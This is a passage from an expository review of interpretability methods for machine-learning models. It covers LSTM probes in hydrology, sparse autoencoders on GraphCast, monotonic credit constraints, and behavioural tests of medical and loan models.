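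A simple test is to round the concept values, replacing each flood's probabilities with its single most likely concept or each X-ray score with a yes or no, and measure the accuracy again. If accuracy barely drops, the concept names capture most of the information the model uses. A large drop would mean that the model depends on details the names don't express, although some of those may be legitimate, such as real uncertainty about a faint shadow.

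### Rules about direction in credit models

Some structural promises hold whatever the model learns. A lender can require that more missed payments never lower an applicant's estimated risk. This is a monotonic constraint, and for a model $f$ it means that

$$f(x_j + \delta,\ \text{other inputs}) \ge f(x_j,\ \text{other inputs}) \quad\text{for every } \delta \ge 0$$

where $x_j$ is the number of missed payments. XGBoost, the program behind the intensive-care and loan models, offers this as a setting. It rejects any question in a tree that would break the rule. One tree might add 0.4 to the log-odds of default for applicants with at least one missed payment, and another might add 0.3 for those with at least three and a low income. Neither number falls as missed payments rise, so the total can't fall either, and converting the total to a probability keeps the order. The scorecards from the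 FICO contest have the same property because their added amounts are never negative.

The rule holds for every possible applicant, including ones unlike any in the training data. Unlike the claim implied by a store's name, it concerns only the model's inputs and outputs, so it holds however training rearranges the inside of the model. An auditor can check it directly by raising the number of missed payments on any application and confirming that the estimated risk doesn't drop.

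The constraint applies only when one input changes and the others stay the same, which seldom happens in real decisions. An applicant who pays off and closes an old credit card has less debt but may also have a shorter credit history on file. The model can satisfy the constraint for both inputs and still raise the applicant's estimated risk. The constraint also does not determine how much an input matters, so a model that ignored missed payments completely would satisfy it.

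People also have to choose the right direction for the constraint. If researchers had constrained the pneumonia model so that asthma couldn't lower its risk estimate, the model would probably have given asthma no effect, because asthma was associated with lower risk in the data. That would have been safer than the original rule, but the model still wouldn't have reflected the fact that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

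## Interpretable because the model's internal states have been decoded

A hybrid model has a store its designers named "soil". A plain LSTM has no such store, but it may learn to track soil moisture because wet ground sends more of the rain to the river. Some researchers therefore search a network's internal numbers for quantities that specialists know. Finding one is a real result, but it doesn't show that the network uses it.

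### What an LSTM keeps in memory

An LSTM's memory consists of cells, each of which holds one number. Every day the network updates each cell's content $c_t$ and calculates an output $h_t$ from it:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and $g_t$ is new information from the day's inputs. If a cell holds 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new information is 0.4, the cell ends the day with $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.92$. With an output gate of 0.5, its output is about 0.36. The network predicts the river's flow from the outputs of all its cells.

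*Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems* (De la Fuente, Ehsani and colleagues, 2024) compares an LSTM cell to a reservoir. The forget gate resembles the share of water that stays from one day to the next, the input gate controls how much enters, and the output gate controls how much the river receives. But a cell's content has no units and can be negative, and the network doesn't subtract the output from what the cell holds. A cell can also mix rain, temperature and any other input, so nobody can tell from the equations alone what it holds.

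### Reading soil moisture from the cells

In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* (2022), Lees, Reece and colleagues trained one LSTM to predict river flow in 669 British basins from rain, temperature, potential evaporation and 21 fixed properties of each basin. Soil moisture and snow depth were neither inputs nor targets.

They then froze the network and trained a probe to read soil moisture from its memory. The probe was a weighted sum of the LSTM's 64 cells:

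$$\hat{s}_t = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{64}\beta_j\,c_{j,t}$$

Here $\hat{s}_t$ is the estimated soil moisture on day $t$, and the $\beta$'s are weights that the probe learns from ERA5-Land, the partly model-based record that other researchers later used to check hybrid models. Lees and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each of four soil depths, with the same weights for every basin. They kept the probes simple so that a good result would reflect the LSTM's memory more than the probe's ability to learn.

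The median correlations between the probes' estimates of soil moisture and ERA5-Land were 0.85, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.77, from the shallowest soil layer to the deepest. For snow depth, the median was 0.84 across the 33 basins where snow matters. The paper's abstract gives these results as $R^2$ above 0.8, but the figures in its text are correlations, and squaring them gives 0.59 to 0.81 for soil and 0.71 for snow. Correlation also ignores constant errors, and the probes often misjudged how wet a basin's soil was on average, even though they tracked its changes well. A more flexible probe largely corrected this.

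A high correlation could arise because the seasons affect both soil moisture and the LSTM's memory. Lees and colleagues therefore retrained the probes on mismatched data. They first paired each basin's soil moisture with the LSTM's memory for a different basin, and then shifted the data by 180 days.

| Soil depth | Correct match | Another basin's memory | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
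| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The probe always does best with memory from the correct basin and date, so the memory does contain information about a particular place and time. But the wrong basin's memory still does well, because British soils tend to be wet and dry at the same times. At 7–28 cm, it accounts for 58% of the variation in soil moisture, against 81% for the right basin's memory. The time shift is also an imperfect control, because moving a yearly cycle by half a year inverts it, and a probe can undo this by reversing the signs of its weights.

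Neither control tests whether the probe's success depends on training the LSTM. Soil moisture follows recent weather, so a probe might do quite well on the raw inputs alone, or on a network with random weights that passes some of them along.

### Information that the model may not use

Suppose an LSTM stores the day's rainfall in one cell and soil wetness in another, but calculates the flow as $Q = 0.6R$, as rainfall model A does. A probe would read the soil wetness perfectly from the second cell, but setting that cell to zero would leave every flow prediction unchanged.

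In the record where wetness always equals rainfall divided by 100, a probe could read wetness without the second cell by giving the rainfall cell a weight of 0.01. The researcher would then report that the network had learned about soil wetness when it had stored only rainfall.

Lees and colleagues argue that their LSTM gets the right results for physically plausible reasons. They reason that training keeps whatever helps to predict the flow, so the soil information must be there because it helps. This is a sensible hypothesis, since soil moisture affects floods. But a memory of recent rain and evaporation also helps to predict the flow, and that memory is enough to estimate soil moisture. The probe therefore can't show whether the LSTM calculates with soil moisture or with recent rain and evaporation.

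More recent hydrology papers also rely on correlation. *Decoding LSTM to Reveal Baseflow Contributions in Fractured and Sedimentary Mountain Basins* (2026) reports strong correlations between an LSTM's internal states and the shallow and deep groundwater flow that a conventional model simulated for a river in New Mexico. The LSTM had 256 cells, so some would probably follow any smooth seasonal curve. The LSTM also substantially overestimated the river's low flows, which is a problem because groundwater supplies most of the water at those times. *Interpreting LSTM and MC-LSTM internal states with hydrological physics* (González Planet and Juez, 2026) identifies "snow cells" in a water-conserving LSTM for four Pyrenean basins. The cells' correlations with snow data exceed 0.5, but a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

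### Different memories behind the same forecast

Retraining a network can change its memory without changing its predictions. Nagumo, Woods and Rico-Ramirez (2026), in *The Unreliable Narrator*, found this when they tried to repeat their own LSTM experiment but no longer had the original software set-up. With different software versions, the NSE in one basin stayed at 0.88 ± 0.01, but the average, spread and other statistics of the cell contents changed noticeably. When they kept the software, random starting values and training data the same, the cells and predictions were identical.

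They also treated the same basin as if it had no flow record. The NSE then fell to 0.31 and varied by 0.15 between software set-ups, although the cells varied no more than before. So when the model had to extrapolate, the software set-up affected its predictions as well as its cells.

De la Fuente and colleagues found even less agreement. They trained a modified single-cell LSTM 20 times on a snowy Colorado basin, from different random starting values. It predicted the flow well, but the cell's content followed no consistent path across the 20 runs. The paths differed because the flow record constrains only the product in the formula $h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t)$, which creates equifinality even within a single cell. For example, an output of 0.36 can come from an output gate of 0.9 and a cell content of 0.42, or from a gate of 0.45 and a content of 1.10.

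These results may not contradict Lees and colleagues, who state that their findings are robust to different random starting values, though they show results from only one. A new probe can produce the same estimate even after changes that make single cells unrecognizable. For example, suppose we reverse the sign of one cell's content in a trained LSTM, together with the weights that feed it and the weights that use it. Every prediction stays the same, but a cell that used to rise as snow built up now falls. A new probe gives that cell the opposite weight and produces the same estimate of snow depth. The same is true if two cells swap places.

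Probes have more trouble with the trade-off between gate and cell. If the output gate changes from day to day, the same cell content can mean different things on different days, and a probe with fixed weights may not recover the quantity. It is unclear how often this happens in a large LSTM. De la Fuente and colleagues' network had one cell, and its gates received up to 256 days of past weather directly, so the cell didn't have to store as much of that history. An LSTM with 64 cells can store the same information in several cells.

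Nagumo and colleagues don't report any new probes on their retrained networks, so their results neither confirm nor refute the claim by Lees and colleagues. Researchers could test it with little compute by training the LSTM 20 times, fitting a new probe to each version, and publishing the range of correlations. If the correlations all stay near 0.9, soil moisture can be reliably read from LSTMs of this kind. Even then, a statement such as "cell 48 stores snow" would apply only to the network in which somebody found that cell.

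### From reading a state to changing it

Mechanistic understanding takes a further step, which is to change an internal state and check whether the predicted effect follows. A probe suggests which change to try. To raise its soil moisture estimate by an amount $\delta$ with the smallest possible change to the cells, a researcher adds

$$\Delta c = \delta\,\frac{\beta}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}$$

where $\beta$ is the list of probe weights and $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares. The researcher then runs the LSTM through the next storm. If the network uses soil moisture as a hydrologist would expect, the predicted flow should rise, and it should rise by more than it does after random changes of the same size. Lees and colleagues did not run this test.

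A probe also has the limitation that it can find only what somebody has already measured. A sparse autoencoder needs no such target. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few recurring patterns, which researchers call features (not to be confused with the inputs that go by the same name). For a list of internal numbers $v$, it finds

$$v \approx b + \sum_j \alpha_j w_j \quad\text{with only a few } \alpha_j \text{ different from zero}$$

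where each $w_j$ is a pattern, $\alpha_j$ is its strength in this case and $b$ is a constant. Researchers use it because a single internal number often responds to several unrelated things, and they hope that each pattern will respond to only one. The autoencoder doesn't name the patterns. People do that afterwards, by looking at when each one is strong.

### A hurricane feature in a weather model

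MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied the method to GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network from Google DeepMind. GraphCast represents the atmosphere at 40,962 points around the globe, using 512 internal numbers for each. MacMillan and Ouellette took these numbers from the middle processing layer and rewrote them using 4,096 features, at most 32 of which could be active at each point on the globe.

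Feature 3243 was strong where there were tropical cyclones. Used alone to detect cyclones, it reached an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 means that a detector finds every case and raises no false alarms. The best of the original 512 numbers scored 0.01, although a probe that combined all 512 would have been a fairer comparison.

MacMillan and Ouellette then changed feature 3243 during a ten-day forecast that started as Hurricane Ida was strengthening in August 2021. At every six-hour step, they raised or lowered the feature by 5%, 10% or 50% and left everything else at that layer unchanged. Raising it produced a stronger hurricane, with faster winds and lower pressure, and lowering it produced a weaker one. The storm kept roughly to its path and died out over land, except at +50%, when it grew without limit, which is physically impossible. For moderate changes, wind and pressure stayed in the balance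 that physics requires around a hurricane's eye. Other cyclones responded similarly.

| Finding in GraphCast | Evidence | Tested by intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical-cyclone feature | Matches labelled storms | Yes |
| Atmospheric-river feature (bands of moist air) | Matches labelled events | No |
| Sea-ice features | Follow the yearly change in ice cover | No |
| Daily and seasonal features | Rise and fall with the day or year | No |
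| Features tied to GraphCast's own grid | Match the layout of its points | No |

The sea-ice result is intriguing because ice cover is not among GraphCast's inputs, but MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that it is only a correlation. Many things in the polar regions follow the same yearly cycle. MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a version of GraphCast with random weights and found daily and seasonal cycles there too, so those cycles alone aren't evidence of anything GraphCast learned. But the random version's strongest features mostly marked regions of the globe, while the trained version's looked more like weather.

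The hurricane experiment is much better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't establish how GraphCast normally predicts hurricanes. The storm may have stayed realistic because the feature captures what a hurricane is, or because GraphCast's later steps corrected a distorted storm to look like a familiar one, a possibility that MacMillan and Ouellette raise themselves. Since they changed only a forecast, the result is about GraphCast and not about real storms.

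### How a successful intervention can mislead

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect even when the proposed mechanism is wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, illustrates this with a network that has three internal numbers and outputs the sum of the last two, $h_2 + h_3$. In one situation, say a wet day, the numbers are $(2, 0, 1)$ and the output is 1. In another, say a dry day, they are $(0, 0, 0)$ and the output is 0.

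Suppose a researcher proposes that $h_1 + h_2$ is the network's "wetness" feature. It equals 2 on the wet day and 0 on the dry day, so the label fits. To test it, the researcher adds 1 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$ on the dry day. The feature rises to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 1, both matching the wet day, so the test appears to be a complete success.

But on a real wet day the second number is 0, and the whole output comes from the third, which isn't part of the feature. The intervention worked by sending a signal along a route that the network doesn't normally use. A better check is to start from the wet day and set each number to its dry-day value, one at a time. Only changing the third number affects the output.

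### A hospital model and a stock-market model

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studies a network that learned to continue patients' health records, such as by predicting the next test or drug. It rewrites the network's 384 internal numbers as 3,072 features, some of which make clinical sense. One is strong when a patient has both high troponin, a sign of heart damage, and a high white-cell count. Another combines three kinds of drug that doctors use to sedate patients on ventilators.

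The intervention was less convincing. Warfarin slows blood clotting, so Sainsbury and colleagues changed features related to it and checked whether the network's simulated clotting tests changed too. In three of four conditions, the effect was larger than for randomly chosen features, but none of the results was statistically significant. The researchers found only 21% of the features again when they repeated the analysis with different random starting values, and they advise readers to treat individual features as illustrations.

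Rewriting the model's state as features also lost information. Sainsbury and colleagues predicted deaths from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records in one large database, with an AUC of 0.836 using the features and 0.914 using the original internal numbers. Counting the events in each record gave 0.864. The features scored 0.997 on records of the whole hospital stay, but those records included entries such as orders for end-of-life care, which reveal the outcome.

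*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) in effect retracts claims from an earlier version of the work. It uses a network trained on about 21 years of daily data for large US companies. The earlier version reported that sparse-autoencoder features identified whether the market was rising, falling or moving sideways with a perfect F1 score, and that these features formed a causal circuit.

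The perfect score came from a leak. Three of the network's inputs overlapped with the definition of the market states, and an extra training task required the network to identify the state. Neither problem alone raised the score above about 0.40, but together they produced 1.00. Roy and colleagues removed both and got the following results.

| Source of the market-state prediction | F1 |
|---|---|
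| Features from the trained network | 0.398 |
| Features from an untrained network | 0.364 |
| Logistic regression on the raw inputs | 0.435 |

A simple model that did not use the network's internal states did slightly better than the decoded features, and the untrained network did almost as well. Roy and colleagues withdrew all five of their original findings, though each had passed the usual checks. They kept one modest result, that a few features correlate with measures of market stress that were not among the inputs. Other researchers could run the same two comparisons on soil moisture decoded from an LSTM.

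No study of this kind seems to have substantial results for models that decide loans. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) strengthens or weakens features such as risk aversion inside a language model that makes economic choices and forecasts. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) trains one set of networks on credit-card default records and measures how strongly each internal variable affects the output. But these networks reproduce customers' records instead of deciding who gets credit, and the study doesn't link any internal variable to a lending concept such as ability to repay.

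### Which evidence supports which claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's insides using a three-step ranking from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest step is association, where two things occur together. Next is intervention, where changing one thing changes another on average. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one step doesn't establish a claim on a higher one.

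| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: a probe reads soil moisture from an LSTM's cells | Soil moisture is readable from this network's memory | The network uses soil moisture to predict flow |
| Intervention: strengthening a feature strengthens forecast hurricanes | Changing this feature changes forecasts in the situations tested | This feature is *the* way the network predicts hurricanes |
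| Counterfactual: for one flood, the network predicts no flood when rerun with a drier memory and everything else unchanged | A drier memory would have changed this prediction | The same is true of other floods |

The middle row shows that strengthening feature 3243 is sufficient to produce a stronger storm. The feature may not be necessary, since other features might have the same effect and GraphCast might still predict hurricanes without this one. A researcher has to remove a feature and show that the prediction fails before calling it necessary. Calling it the only mechanism also requires ruling out the alternatives.

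The hard part of running a counterfactual on a neural network is deciding what "everything else unchanged" means. Anyone with the model can rerun the same case with one number changed, but if a researcher makes the soil memory drier on Monday, the LSTM will update its other cells differently on Tuesday. Holding those cells at their old values and letting them change measure different effects on the flood, so the paper has to state which it did.

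Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. The reading often depends on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use to mean only that a probe can read a quantity and others use to mean that the model calculates with it. They accept that the mismatch may often reflect the field's habits of speech and not bad experiments. A hydrologist who reads that an LSTM "encodes soil moisture" has to check whether anyone changed the cell states or only probed them.

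## Agreement with expert expectations as evidence

Whatever kind of explanation they offer, papers often conclude that the model must be sound because the explanation lists the factors experts expect. This agreement makes the explanation plausible, but it is weak evidence that the model is sound, because the explanation can list the right factors even when the model gets their effects wrong.

### Pumping and recharge in a Chinese river basin

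Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling*, make this argument about wells in the Heihe River basin, a dry, heavily irrigated part of China. They trained an LSTM and an attention-based transformer to predict groundwater levels from past levels, pumping, rain, temperature and recharge (water that seeps down into the ground).

SHAP ranked pumping and recharge as the main outside influences, ahead of rain and temperature, as a hydrologist would expect in such a dry place. Chen and colleagues concluded that both models "correctly capture the core drivers and physical mechanisms".

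The same paper has a better test of that conclusion. Chen and colleagues used the models to predict water levels two years ahead with more or less pumping, and then with more or less recharge. More pumping should lower the level, and more recharge should raise it. The table shows the lowest predicted level, in metres, at one of the two wells they examined.

| Change in the input | Pumping, LSTM | Pumping, transformer | Recharge, LSTM | Recharge, transformer |
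|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 1,383.98 | 1,384.79 | 1,385.20 | 1,385.42 |
| −10% | 1,384.25 | 1,384.87 | 1,385.04 | 1,385.38 |
| +10% | 1,384.73 | 1,384.88 | 1,384.60 | 1,384.87 |
| +20% | 1,384.98 | 1,384.87 | 1,384.51 | 1,384.83 |

In the LSTM, the lowest level rises by a metre as pumping increases. In both models, it falls by more than half a metre as recharge increases. The paper's text describes the opposite LSTM response to recharge, so the recharge rows may be in the wrong order. Misordered rows don't explain the pumping results, because reversing them would correct the LSTM but make the transformer's count of days below a safety threshold fall as pumping increases. That count now rises from 80 to 123, as it should.

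The error matters because Chen and colleagues use these runs to recommend pumping limits. They allow the level to stay below the threshold for up to 180 days. In the printed results, the LSTM predicts 186 days below the threshold when pumping falls by 20%, which is over the limit, but only 156 days when pumping rises by 20%. They conclude that the well can tolerate 20% more pumping, the largest increase they tried.

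Both models had an $R^2$ of about 0.99 at this well, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem. That score was also easier to get than it looks, because Chen and colleagues drew a smooth curve through 276 monthly values to produce 841, and most of the values the models had to predict came from that curve.

### How a wrong model can name the right drivers

Suppose that farmers irrigate with pumped groundwater and half of it always seeps back. Recharge $R$ is then half of pumping $P$ throughout the record. Two models of the monthly change in stored groundwater, in millimetres, fit that record equally well:

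$$\text{Correct: } \Delta S = R - P \qquad\qquad \text{Wrong: } \Delta S = P - 3R$$

In a month with 20 mm of pumping and 10 mm of recharge, both models predict a loss of 10 mm. If rain and temperature are also among the inputs, interventional SHAP gives them values of zero in both models and ranks pumping and recharge in the top two places. But if pumping rises to 22 mm while recharge stays at 10 mm, the correct model predicts a loss of 12 mm, while the wrong one predicts a loss of 8 mm, which would mean that extra pumping saves water. A ranking can't reveal this mistake, though in a formula this simple, a SHAP chart showing the direction of each effect would.

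How much an expected ranking should reassure anyone depends on how often unsound models produce it too. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{expected})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{expected})} = \frac{P(\text{expected}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{expected}\mid\text{unsound})}\times\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}$$

Suppose a model has an even chance of being sound. If 95% of sound models and 80% of unsound ones rank the expected drivers highest, seeing that ranking raises the chance only from 50% to 54%. Passing a test that 95% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones pass would raise it to 83%. These rates are invented, but the rate for unsound models is probably high in practice, because researchers choose inputs they already expect to matter. The groundwater models had only four outside inputs, so even a random ranking would put pumping and recharge on top one time in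 six, and a model that fits the data at all should do so far more often.

### When the result is a surprise

An unexpected result is also hard to interpret, because either the model or the experts could be wrong. Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, show one way to investigate. They first wrote down how a river should respond to 10% more rain or a 1 °C rise in temperature. They then compared an LSTM trained on 671 US basins with two bucket models, in 12 basins where all three fitted past data well.

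All the models predicted more flow with more rain. In warm, low-lying basins, extra warmth should reduce the flow because more water evaporates. The bucket models predicted this reduction, but the LSTM often predicted an increase, especially during floods. The LSTM might have learned something from its hundreds of basins that hydrologists had missed. Comparing it with the bucket models couldn't show whether it had, because hydrologists built their own expectations into those models.

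Reichert and colleagues therefore retrained the LSTM on sets with progressively fewer high-altitude basins. When trained only on the 211 basins with an average elevation below 300 m, it mostly predicted less flow with warming. All versions fitted the past data very well, but the direction of the predicted effect depended on which other basins were in the training data. This suggests an error in the LSTM rather than a discovery about warm rivers. If every version and every bucket model had contradicted the experts in the same way, the experts would have had more reason to doubt themselves, though the models could still have shared a flaw.

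Reichert and colleagues' experiment is a behavioural test. It is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation because the researchers commit to an answer before running the model, and the model can fail to give it.

### Warm days without rain

A larger study suggests that the temperature error is common. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, examined an LSTM in 672 North American catchments (another word for river basins) where it predicted flow accurately. They used impulse responses, which describe how flow changes over the following days after a brief change in one input. For a temperature rise of $\delta$ on day $t$, the response $\tau$ days later is

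$$r(\tau) = \frac{Q_{t+\tau}(T_t+\delta) - Q_{t+\tau}(T_t)}{\delta}$$

where $Q$ is the predicted flow and $T_t$ is the original temperature. In a basin fed by rain, a warm spell without rain adds no water, so $r$ should be zero or slightly negative. In over 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, it was positive: short rises in temperature increased the predicted flow and made it arrive faster, even without rain.

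Changing temperature alone may create unnatural weather, because a real warm spell also raises potential evaporation, the amount of water the air could take up. Potential evaporation is a separate input to the LSTM, and the network may never have been trained on one rising without the other. However, *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, the team's journal article on the work, reports that in most rain-dominated catchments a short rise in potential evaporation also increased the predicted flow. Raising both inputs together is therefore unlikely to correct the error, since each pushes the prediction in the wrong direction.

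In snowy catchments, the LSTM often treated potential evaporation as a driver of snowmelt. Potential evaporation rises in the same warm weather that melts snow, so it works as a proxy for temperature, though evaporation itself doesn't melt snow. An importance chart for such a model might look reasonable, since hydrologists expect to see potential evaporation as an input.

Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes. Warmth and flow can be correlated because both vary with the seasons, even if neither causes the other. A model trained on snowy and rainy basins together may also apply the melt response it learned from snowy basins to basins with no snow. The retraining experiment by Reichert and colleagues supports this second explanation. Possible remedies include accounting more for basin type during training and changing how the inputs enter the model.

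### Whether a wrong relationship is worth explaining

Maier, Taghikhah and colleagues (2024), in *How much X is in XAI*, argue that hydrologists have the wrong priorities and should build models that reliably capture the relationships in the data before explaining them. They see "little value in explaining AI-derived relationships" that do not reflect real processes, and they think this is common because researchers pursue predictive accuracy with models that have thousands or millions of poorly defined parameters. They also point out that many explanation methods closely resemble sensitivity analysis, which hydrologists have long used.

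The argument is right about learning from models. A hydrologist can't learn how rivers respond to heat from an LSTM that has the response backwards. But the argument goes too far as a general rule, because explaining a bad model can reveal that it is bad. Bayati and colleagues call their method explainable AI, and its most useful result was a description of relationships that the model had learned but that don't exist in nature.

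### Comparing the model with the river

The tests so far depend on experts knowing the right answer. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, proposes comparing the model with measurements instead. A researcher uses one statistical method to estimate how river flow responds to rain, first from the measured rain and flow and then from the same rain and the model's flow. The response can vary with how hard it rains and how wet the ground already is. If the two estimates differ, the model doesn't behave like the river, whatever its overall score. Kirchner and colleagues first suggested this kind of comparison thirty years ago. He considers reliance on overall scores a problem for equation-based models as well as neural networks.

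The comparison can also give the size of a change when an expert may be sure only of its direction. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison over decades in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, training models on data from 1960 to 1990 and testing them on the warmer years from 2000 to 2023. Measured average flow fell by between 4.6% and 9.4%, while the LSTM's predicted flow fell by between 8.5% and 12.6%. The LSTM would therefore have passed a test of direction alone. A hybrid and the bucket model HBV came closer to the measured change, even though the LSTM had the best median NSE (0.74 to 0.79, against 0.68 to 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.53 to 0.56 for HBV).

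But measurements show only what happened together. If warm spells in a basin usually follow wet weeks, the records will show high flow after warm days. A model that copied this pattern would match the river's record and still be wrong about the effect of warmth alone. To find that error, researchers need to change the inputs in a controlled way and use theory or an experiment to determine the right response.

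### Equation-based models need testing too

The largest set of behavioural tests in hydrology is *HydroTuring*, the benchmark on which a flood-forecasting LSTM failed whenever its inputs fell outside the range of its training data. Its 37 tests check whether a model conserves water, energy and momentum. A typical test gives the model the same month of weather in hourly and then daily steps, and the model must predict the same total flow both times. The developers checked the tests on 18 models known to be physically exact, which had to pass, and 59 deliberately broken ones, which had to fail.

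One of the broken models loses 15% of its water. When fitted to a river's record, it had an NSE of 0.93, compared with 0.97 for a model that loses none. Under a widely cited guideline, anything above 0.75 is very good, so a hydrologist who looked only at the score would have accepted both.

The 32 models in the evaluation included three of the exact ones, 22 process-based models and seven AI models. None exceeded the 5% limit on water lost over a whole record, so the 15% leak shows what NSE can miss but is not a typical fault. The models failed in other ways. One process-based model had 363 mm of water in soil that could hold only 320 mm. In another test, people withdrew 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years, but 20 of the 27 models that could be tested showed no change in any part of their water budget. A water manager could not use those models to decide how much water farmers may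 take.

Process-based models passed 76% of the tests that applied to them and AI models passed 74%, so a model built on equations still needs testing. But these similar pass rates are weak evidence about ordinary neural networks, because five of the seven AI models were snapshots of one mass-conserving perceptron at different points in training. The only plain LSTM passed 5 of 11 tests.

Another 49% of the 1,184 model-test pairs produced no result, mostly because the model did not report the quantity the test required. For example, a model that outputs only river flow can't fail a test of soil moisture. Its developers may then say it has no known physical errors, even though nobody could have found any.

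Neural networks also do better on some behavioural tests. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) made small changes to the weather inputs for 1,347 German catchments, chosen to damage each prediction most. LSTMs generally withstood these changes better than HBV. But an LSTM that handles small input errors well can still handle a warm spell badly.

### Patients who get worse

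Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, using models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. They took data from real patients who had survived with healthy readings and moved one or more vital signs into a dangerous range. The estimated risk should then rise enough to trigger an alert.

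By the paper's overall count, the models missed 66% of the injuries in these artificial cases. When only one vital sign was dangerous, logistic regression and an LSTM each caught about 38% of cases, and an LSTM that first processes each measurement separately caught 22%. XGBoost, the type of model Karim and colleagues used for intensive care, reacted little to the changes.

Blood glucose and temperature ranked high in input importance, as a doctor would expect. But the LSTM's estimate barely changed when glucose became dangerously high or low, and it didn't change in response to a high fever. The ranking alone would have given doctors the impression that the model responded to these dangerous values.

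Logistic regression, a readable model, did no better. When Pias and colleagues raised six vital signs to dangerous levels at once, its risk estimate fell in every case. It also missed patients whose breathing and heartbeat were both dangerously slow, because its estimate can move in only one direction as a reading rises, although very low and very high readings are both dangerous.

The test is harsh in some respects. Patients with one extreme reading for two days and otherwise perfect health may not exist, so the test cases were far from the models' training data. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases, and the researchers took the expected answers for the rest from published healthy ranges. Prompt treatment may also have lowered the recorded death rate among patients with dangerous readings, as with pneumonia patients who had asthma. A modest estimate of their risk could then be accurate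 but still a poor basis for an alarm.

### Borrowers who pay later

Credit models are easier to test because lenders agree on whether many inputs should raise or lower the estimated risk. The benchmark *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) lists these expectations for several loan datasets. For example, the estimated risk should rise with more payment delays and, for companies, fall with more working capital. Anyone with access to a model can test it against such a list by changing one input at a time.

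Some of the listed expectations are debatable. One is that, among credit-card customers in Taiwan, a higher credit limit means higher risk. A larger debt is harder to repay, but banks also tend to give high limits to customers they already consider safe. A model that links high limits to low risk may therefore describe these customers correctly, even though it fails the test.

A model can also pass every one-input test and still reward bad behaviour. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) gives an example from a popular public dataset that records how many times each borrower has been 30–59, 60–89, and 90 or more days late. The model is additive, with one curve per count, and each curve has the right direction, so another late payment of any kind never lowers the predicted risk.

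Take a borrower with one payment in each group, written (1, 1, 1). If the borrower leaves the most recent bill unpaid for another month, it moves from the first group to the second, and the record becomes (0, 2, 1). The risk should rise, but the model lowers it. With $f_{30}$ and $f_{60}$ as the curves for the first two groups, this happens whenever

$$f_{60}(2) - f_{60}(1) < f_{30}(1) - f_{30}(0)$$

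Suppose the first 30–59-day delay adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default, while a second 60–89-day delay adds only 0.3. If a borrower waits another month to pay, the delay moves from the first category to the second, which removes 0.5, adds 0.3 and improves the borrower's score. To catch this, a lender has to change both inputs together, as a real delay would.

Such reversals can appear even when longer delays really are worse. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) simulated data in which every effect had the right direction, then added random noise. In the noisy averages, the rule for a single input failed in 5.4% of cases for one input and 21.6% for another, and the rule for comparing the two failed in 69.2%. A model that fits its data closely can therefore score a later payment more favorably, while its list of important inputs still includes late payments, as a loan officer expects.

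## What happens when people use explanations

A lender can test a credit model without involving its loan officers, but to find out whether explanations improve its lending, it also has to test the officers who use them. In most of the experiments described here, a good model's predictions helped people. Explanations usually added little, and some made people follow wrong predictions more closely.

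### A biased model with a heatmap

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw nine cases, according to The Hospitalist. The AI's predictions came with a heatmap of the chest X-ray for 226 clinicians and without one for the other 231.

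Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction.

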